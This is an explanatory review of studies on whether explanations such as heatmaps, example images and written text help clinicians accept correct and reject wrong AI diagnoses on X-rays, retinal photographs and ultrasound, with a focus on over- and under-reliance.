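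The display could still be useful in medicine, where accepting a missed fracture can do far more harm than querying a correct result. For a fracture classifier, the equivalent display would show the nearest fracture X-ray beside the nearest normal one. The bird experiment suggests that this would help doctors catch more errors but also lead them to question more correct results.

Letting users steer the comparison seems to add little. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always improve human-AI team's classification accuracy* (2024), 18 machine-learning experts could redirect the classifier's attention and see how its prediction changed. They were 73.6% accurate, compared with 72.7% for a fixed display of matched patches.

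### Examples chosen to teach the model's behaviour

Instead of images that resemble the patient's, Bayesian Teaching looks for a small set from which a learner would correctly infer what the model will answer. For a candidate set D and the model's answer:

P(D | answer) = P(answer | D) × P(D) / (sum of the same product over all candidate sets)

P(answer | D) is the probability that a simulated learner, trained only on the example set D, gives the model's answer for the patient's image. P(D) is any prior preference among the sets. Suppose there are three equally preferred sets, and the learner gives the model's answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 1.5, gives the sets probabilities of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. The first set is therefore the best choice, even if its examples look nothing like the patient's X-ray.

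Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, applied this to a network that detects pneumothorax. Each set contained four X-rays: one pneumothorax the network found, one it missed, one false alarm, and one correct negative. The software tried 10,000 sets for each patient and kept one that made the learner almost certain to reach the network's answer. Readers saw the four X-rays with their true diagnoses, the network's answers and heatmaps.

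The heatmaps showed the network's pixel-by-pixel estimates of where the pneumothorax was, rather than attributions. The network derived its diagnosis from those same estimates.

Seven radiology residents and one medical student took part. In the first eight cases, they predicted the network's diagnosis and got six right on average, although the network was wrong in half of the cases. Folke and colleagues conclude that the explanations worked. But the participants had just seen the heatmap for the patient's X-ray, and a large bright area mostly reveals the network's diagnosis. There was no group without explanations, so we don't know how much the examples contributed.

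In 16 further cases, the readers saw the network's diagnosis and decided whether to certify it for similar images. They certified it in 46 of the 64 decisions where it was right and in 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. Half of the cases showed a heatmap alone, and half showed examples as well. Adding the examples made no reliable difference. The readers' decisions mostly followed their own diagnosis, and in 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications they gave agreement with the network as a reason.

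Folke and colleagues combined examples with heatmaps because of their earlier experiment on ordinary pictures, *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021). They report that examples helped people recognise when the classifier was right, while heatmaps helped them notice when it was wrong. Without explanations, participants tended to assume that the classifier would see what they saw, which makes a classifier easy to predict when it is right and hard to predict when it is wrong. A heatmap that highlighted an irrelevant part of the picture could lead them to question that assumption.

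The 2021 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues supports only the first half of this finding. When people saw nearest neighbours, the share of correct labels they accepted rose from 86% to 89% on everyday photographs and from 75% to 80% on dogs. Grad-CAM did not help people catch errors. They rejected slightly fewer wrong labels with it than with confidence alone, 59% compared with 61% on everyday photographs and 39% compared with 42% on dogs.

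### Why the experiments disagree

| | Photographs and dogs | Chest X-rays, 220 physicians | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Mostly lay people | Physicians | Seven residents, one student |
| Task | Accept or reject a label | Make a diagnosis | Predict or certify the network |
| Source of the marked region | Computed from the classifier, except in one group | Drawn by radiologists | The network's estimate of the lesion |
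| Source of the other images | Nearest neighbours in the predicted class | Chosen by radiologists | Bayesian Teaching |
| Share of wrong AI answers | About two thirds | One quarter | Half |

The difference in task probably explains much of why the results differ between photographs and chest X-rays. A lay person checking the label "lorikeet" can see the bird but may not know what a lorikeet looks like, so pictures of lorikeets help. A physician knows what a broken rib looks like but may not have noticed the one on the screen, so a box around it is more useful. A resident who has seldom seen a particular fracture might need both the box and similar images.

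In the physician trial, radiologists drew the boxes to mimic a realistic, high-performing system. A heatmap computed from a real fracture classifier can miss the fracture even when the diagnosis is right, and the gain of 7.5 points might then shrink or disappear. Similarly, the nearest neighbours retrieved by a real model can be less typical of the diagnosis than an image a radiologist has picked to illustrate it.

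*Fool Me Once?* (2024) could explain several of these results. It reports that explanations help people when the explanation and the AI's answer are both right or both wrong. An explanation full of errors makes people do worse when the answer is correct, and a correct explanation leads them to accept a wrong answer. If the AI names the wrong breed of dog, a heatmap centred on the dog's face can mislead in this second way, because it highlights a sensible place and gives no reason for doubt.

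With fractures, whether an explanation can help may therefore depend on the type of error. If a classifier mistakes a blood vessel channel for a crack, a box around the channel shows the doctor what to check. If it misses a crack, there is nothing to box, and the nearest normal wrists may look reassuringly similar. In the physician trial, ChestAId made one error of this second type when it reported a chest with a hiatus hernia as normal. Only 5 of the 23 doctors in the box group and 5 of the 25 in the comparison group diagnosed the hernia.

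## Doctors shown heatmaps when the model is wrong

Unlike the trial with 220 physicians, several experiments included advice without an explanation, so they can show whether explanations help doctors reject wrong advice. These experiments were about eyes, chests and unborn babies rather than fractures, but one tested Integrated Gradients (IG).

### IG heatmaps for eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors grade it on a five-step scale from photographs of the back of the eye. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019), Sayres, Taly and colleagues had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 of these photographs. The doctors graded unaided, with the model's grades, or with the model's grades and an IG heatmap. The model's grades appeared as a bar chart of its scores for each of the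 five steps.

The table shows how well the doctors detected moderate or worse disease.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Grades and IG heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Most of the gain came from the grades. Adding the heatmap raised sensitivity by 1.2 percentage points and lowered specificity by 0.6 points, and the confidence intervals overlap for both. If 200 of 1,000 patients had moderate or worse disease, these average changes would mean about two more cases found and five more false alarms.

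Showing doctors the model's grades with heatmaps made them more accurate at choosing the exact grade for patients with retinopathy (p < 0.001) but less accurate for patients without it (p = 0.006). Most patients in screening don't have retinopathy. About 70% of the photographs showed none, according to Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019), an interview with one of the researchers, who is also a consultant to Google.

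*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) reports a version of the analysis with nine doctors and 1,804 photographs. For diseased eyes, the doctors chose the exact grade in 47.5% of cases unaided, 56.9% with the model's grades, and 61.5% with both the grades and heatmaps. The model alone was right in 57.5% of these cases.

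The doctors' accuracy minus the model's was −0.6 points with grades and +4.0 with heatmaps. Each case that a doctor gets right and the model gets wrong raises this difference, and each case where the reverse happens lowers it. Doctors with heatmaps therefore corrected the model more often than they replaced a correct grade with a wrong one.

That could mean IG helped doctors reject bad advice, or that the heatmaps made them choose higher grades in general. With rescaled colours, even a healthy eye's heatmap usually has some coloured spots, and these may have pushed grades up. Doctors would then correct the model's underestimates in diseased eyes but make new errors in healthy ones. The loss of accuracy in healthy eyes fits this second explanation better. To decide between the two, we would need results split by whether the model's grade was right.

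Compared with grades alone, heatmaps helped most when the model was uncertain about a diseased eye, when the photograph was poor, or when advanced disease had signs that doctors often miss, such as scars from laser treatment. In these cases a heatmap can draw attention to a lesion, as the box did for the broken rib in the physician trial.

The doctors' expertise probably mattered more than the display. Modern Retina reports that general ophthalmologists reached about the model's accuracy with either kind of help, while retina specialists matched the model without help and exceeded it with help. A doctor can exceed the model's accuracy only by correctly overruling it at least some of the time.

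*Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), Google's account of the study, describes an eye with moderate disease for which the model scored "no disease" highest. Two of three unaided doctors also judged the eye healthy. All three doctors who saw the model's scores graded it correctly, perhaps because the bar chart of scores also had a visible bar for "moderate". Google chose the example, so it shows only that this can happen. Fracture software could offer something similar by displaying a score of 0.40 instead of just "no fracture".

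Developers have since used the study as a reason to limit IG to positive results. The screening system in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (2025) groups the pixels with the most credit into clusters and circles each cluster, but only when the model predicts disease. This keeps distracting marks off most healthy eyes. However, the system still draws circles when the model wrongly predicts disease, and it doesn't circle lesions the model misses.

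### Radiologists and false positives on chest X-rays

In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays*, two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, each assessed 240 predictions of six findings, such as a mass or an enlarged heart. Half of the predictions were deliberately chosen false positives. The radiologists saw every prediction twice, once with three heatmaps side by side, from the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and IG. The other time, they saw a short looping video in which a second network removed the features that had raised the score, along with a heatmap of the changes.

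The radiologists rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5. With a perfect explanation, they would rate every correct prediction 5 and every false positive 1.

| Finding | Video minus heatmaps, correct predictions | Video minus heatmaps, false positives |
|---|---|---|
| All six | +0.15 (p = 0.01) | +0.04 (p = 0.57) |
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | +0.23 | −0.03 |

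The videos made the radiologists slightly more confident in correct predictions but no more suspicious of wrong ones. The gap in confidence between the two widened by 0.11 points. If the published spreads are standard deviations over 240 ratings of each kind, the margin of error is about 0.18 either way, so this small improvement is uncertain. The researchers say that detecting false positives was challenging.

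The mass predictions suggest that an altered image might help when the classifier mistakes a visible structure for the finding. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a device that doctors implant under the skin to give drugs, for a mass. The video then showed the port shrinking, so the radiologist could see what the classifier had responded to. A video that shrank a blood vessel channel in a wrist could similarly expose a false fracture alarm.

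One of the radiologists also came to believe that the model used chest tubes to predict pneumothorax, so explanations can prompt an expert to suspect a shortcut. The experiment can't show how well IG prompted this suspicion, because all three heatmaps appeared together and the radiologists never rated a prediction without an explanation.

### A model biased on purpose

The largest test of heatmaps shown with bad advice is a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). It recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

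Each participant first assessed two patients unaided, then six more with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three, from a model that the researchers had biased. Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

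The unaided accuracy was 73.0%. Adding the published changes to it gives the other figures.

| Predictions | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The published difference is 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Heatmaps might therefore have prevented nearly two thirds of the loss, or made it slightly worse.

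Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. The interval is too wide to rule out a partial benefit, but the trial does rule out a full one, because even with heatmaps clinicians lost between 4.9 and 13.2 points compared with reading unaided. Heatmaps came with a gain of 2.3 points when the model was biased and 1.5 points when it was sound. If clinicians had been using the heatmaps to detect the bias, the gain with the biased model should have been clearly larger than the gain with the sound one.

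These clinicians had the patient's history and test results, so they were better equipped to reject a wrong prediction than a radiologist with one wrist X-ray. They still followed the biased model often enough to lose 11 points of accuracy. An age bias is also hard to see in a heatmap, as it would have been at Mount Sinai, because signs of age can appear in the same parts of the image as the disease.

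### Text, heatmaps and the correctness of the explanation

*Fool Me Once?* separates errors in the advice from errors in the explanation, which the trial of biased models combined. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. For each one, the software suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion was right in 70% of cases.

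The participants judged 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: advice alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, and with both. The researchers told them that each condition used a different AI model, but all four actually used the same image classifier. The written explanations came from a network trained on sentences from real radiology reports.

Three radiologists decided whether each suggestion was right and rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its content was clinically correct. These ratings don't measure how faithfully the explanations reflect the classifier.

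Averaged over all cases, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, participants with written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Written explanations misled participants most when they were well rated and the advice was wrong, making participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the advice than if they had seen no explanation.

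Explanations generally helped when they and the advice were both right or both wrong. In one case, the software wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and its poor explanations helped participants notice the mistake. In another, it correctly suggested that the patient had inhaled food or fluid, but poor explanations lowered participants' accuracy.

When the explanation and advice didn't match, heatmaps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation, and heatmaps with text reduced it by 3.9 (p = 0.06). When they matched, heatmaps with text raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation and by 4.5 points over heatmaps alone, so heatmaps alone raised it by only about 1.8 points.

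From these figures one can estimate how often an explanation has to match the advice to be worth showing. If a share s of cases match, heatmaps break even when:

1.8 × s = 4.9 × (1 − s), so s ≈ 0.73

The same calculation gives about 0.38 for heatmaps with text. Both figures are rough, because each difference has its own margin of error and the paper also gives a lower figure, 4.3 points, for the combination's gain. But they show why a heatmap can be harmful on balance even if it is right more often than not.

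The quality of an explanation may match the correctness of the advice more often in ordinary use than in the experiment. The researchers picked cases so that good and bad explanations were about equally common, whereas explanations of wrong advice generally contain less correct information. A hospital could estimate how often the two match for its own fracture software by having radiologists rate a sample of heatmaps, including some for known errors.

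Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which display to use, because the one they liked best also led them to accept the most errors. On average, they ranked written explanations first and heatmaps last, below advice with no explanation. They also judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both gave advice of the same quality.

### Sonographers and prototypes

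The experiments above used heatmaps, text and altered images. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested explanations closer to nearest neighbours. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. The model, a prototype network like the one for vertebral fractures, compared parts of each new image with parts of training images and gave its estimate as a range of about two weeks.

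Each participant first judged 65 images unaided. At least a day later, they judged the same images with the model's estimate, and at least a day after that, with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed up to four matching regions from training images, with heatmaps.

| | Unaided | With the estimate | With the explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
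| Estimates inside the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own estimate, 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm", 1 to 5 | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The drop in error from 23.5 to 15.7 days is statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the further drop to 14.3 is not (p = 0.6). The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better by copying it. They stuck to their own estimates surprisingly often, given that they normally measure the fetus and consult a growth chart, and sonographers are not trained to judge age by appearance.

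A study of brain scans found a similar pattern among 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap, according to the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. Again, only the gain from adding the prediction was significant.

Individual sonographers' results varied widely around the average. With the explanations added, six participants' errors fell by up to 7.1 days, and four participants' errors rose by up to 4.6 days. One of those who improved most increased their agreement with the model from 49% of images to 98%. A participant whose agreement fell from 97% to 69% became 4.4 days less accurate, and wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

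A third found that the highlighted regions were often unrelated to the image, and that the explanation sometimes compared the back of the skull with the forehead. Even if this criticism of the explanation was fair, it could still be a poor reason to reject the age estimate, because the model was usually more accurate than the doctors.

Age, experience and attitudes to AI didn't predict who would benefit, but ten people are too few to rule out a link. Participants who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to have improved (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error). No group saw the estimates twice without explanations, so part of the variation may be due to differences between sessions.

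### Measuring appropriate reliance

Nicolson and colleagues compare the model's error with the participant's own unaided error, because an estimate in days is rarely exactly right and so can't simply be marked correct or wrong. The participant should move towards the model's estimate only when it is closer to the truth than her own.

Suppose the true age is 210 days:

| First estimate | Model's estimate | Final estimate | Result |
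|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 205 | 200 | Appropriate: moved towards a better estimate |
| 190 | 205 | 190 | Under-reliance: ignored a better estimate |
| 208 | 200 | 208 | Appropriate: ignored a worse estimate |
| 208 | 200 | 204 | Over-reliance: moved towards a worse estimate |

Appropriate reliance, the share of images in the first and third categories, was 65.8% with the estimates alone and 69.2% with explanations. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). With explanations, participants ignored a good estimate (under-reliance) about twice as often as they accepted a bad one (over-reliance).

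The measure is more informative than a trust questionnaire, but a move of one day counts as much as a move of fifteen. A move can also count as over-reliance even when it improves the answer. If the true age is 210 days, the first estimate is 208 and the model's is 214, a participant who settles on 210 has moved towards the worse estimate and reached the right answer. Nicolson and colleagues accept this because they want to judge whether the behaviour was justified, not whether it improved the estimate.

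The score also needs to be compared with that of a user who always moves towards the model. If the model is better than the user on 80% of images, this strategy scores 80% without any judgement. A high score can therefore mean that the user is discerning or that the model is good. Reporting over-reliance and under-reliance separately reduces this confusion.

A fracture classifier's yes-or-no answer is either right or wrong, so the earlier count of how often radiographers agreed with right answers and with wrong ones is enough for classifiers.

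### Trust and correct rejection

The experiments differ in how directly they measure the response to bad advice.

| Study | Opinions recorded | Closest measure of rejecting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sayres and colleagues | Confidence in the grade | Accuracy in eyes with and without disease |
| *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* | Confidence in the prediction | Confidence in false positives |
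| Jabbour and colleagues | Not a main outcome | Accuracy with biased predictions |
| *Fool Me Once?* | Preference, usefulness | Accuracy when the advice was wrong |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Trust, confidence | Over-reliance |

Much of the wider literature measures only opinions. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) covers ten studies of how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five, didn't change significantly in three, and rose or fell depending on the explanation in two. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 evaluations, typically with fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally raised trust and diagnostic confidence,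 and often increased mental effort.

Higher trust helps only when the advice is correct. In one study reviewed by Rosenbacke and colleagues, 41 doctors and pharmacists used a decision aid for chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect ones.

*Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees. Their most common reason for wanting a model to be explainable was to have confidence and trust in using it. Another frequent answer was to understand and check the features behind its output. A display can increase radiologists' trust in a model without helping them understand or check those features.

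### Would training or better design change the results?

Most participants in these experiments were new to the displays they saw, and none in the ultrasound study had used heatmaps to analyse images before. Nicolson and colleagues argue that clinicians reason with measurements and anatomical landmarks, so an explanation based on visual resemblance may divert effort from the diagnosis. They propose explanations tied to diagnostic guidelines, clearer interfaces and training. On this view, the wide differences between participants result from flawed design and are not fixed.

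Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts that made users examine an explanation reduced overreliance, and other work in which knowing a model's accuracy changed how much people relied on it. In the retinopathy study, grading time fell fastest with heatmaps, so practice evidently made them quicker to use. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe proposals from design sessions with eight practitioners that would still need to be tested in a trial, such as showing an alternative recommendation or requiring the user to confirm a decision.

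The newer evidence isn't enough to support the argument. The ultrasound participants received written instructions and demonstration videos but still reacted in opposite ways, though the researchers deliberately didn't tell them how to use the explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only a few studies as having a low risk of bias. One of them randomly assigned 118 people to three kinds of explanation, and altered images did better than two kinds of attribution on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants weren't medical experts, and those outcomes don't show whether people would reject a wrong diagnosis.

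Improving explanations could make matters worse. In *Fool Me Once?*, a clinically correct explanation of wrong advice misled people more than a bad one. A developer who improves heatmaps until they always mark a sensible part of the bone may remove the oddities that would have warned a doctor. For catching errors, the improvement that matters is a closer link between the quality of the explanation and that of the prediction. Training can't supply that link if the explanation lacks it.

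The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can correctly interpret its output, taking into account the interpretation tools available. Nicolson and colleagues read this as assuming that explanations improve oversight, but some clinicians in their study did worse when shown explanations. They suggest that regulators assess the clinician and the software together.

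Researchers could test training by swapping the explanations without telling the doctors. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which clinicians received the model's usual insulin dose with a scrambled explanation. A fracture study could show half of the doctors the classifier's own heatmaps and the other half heatmaps from other patients, with the same mix of right and wrong predictions for both groups. If trained doctors rejected no more errors with the real heatmaps than with the swapped ones, the training would have taught them caution but not how to get information from a heatmap.
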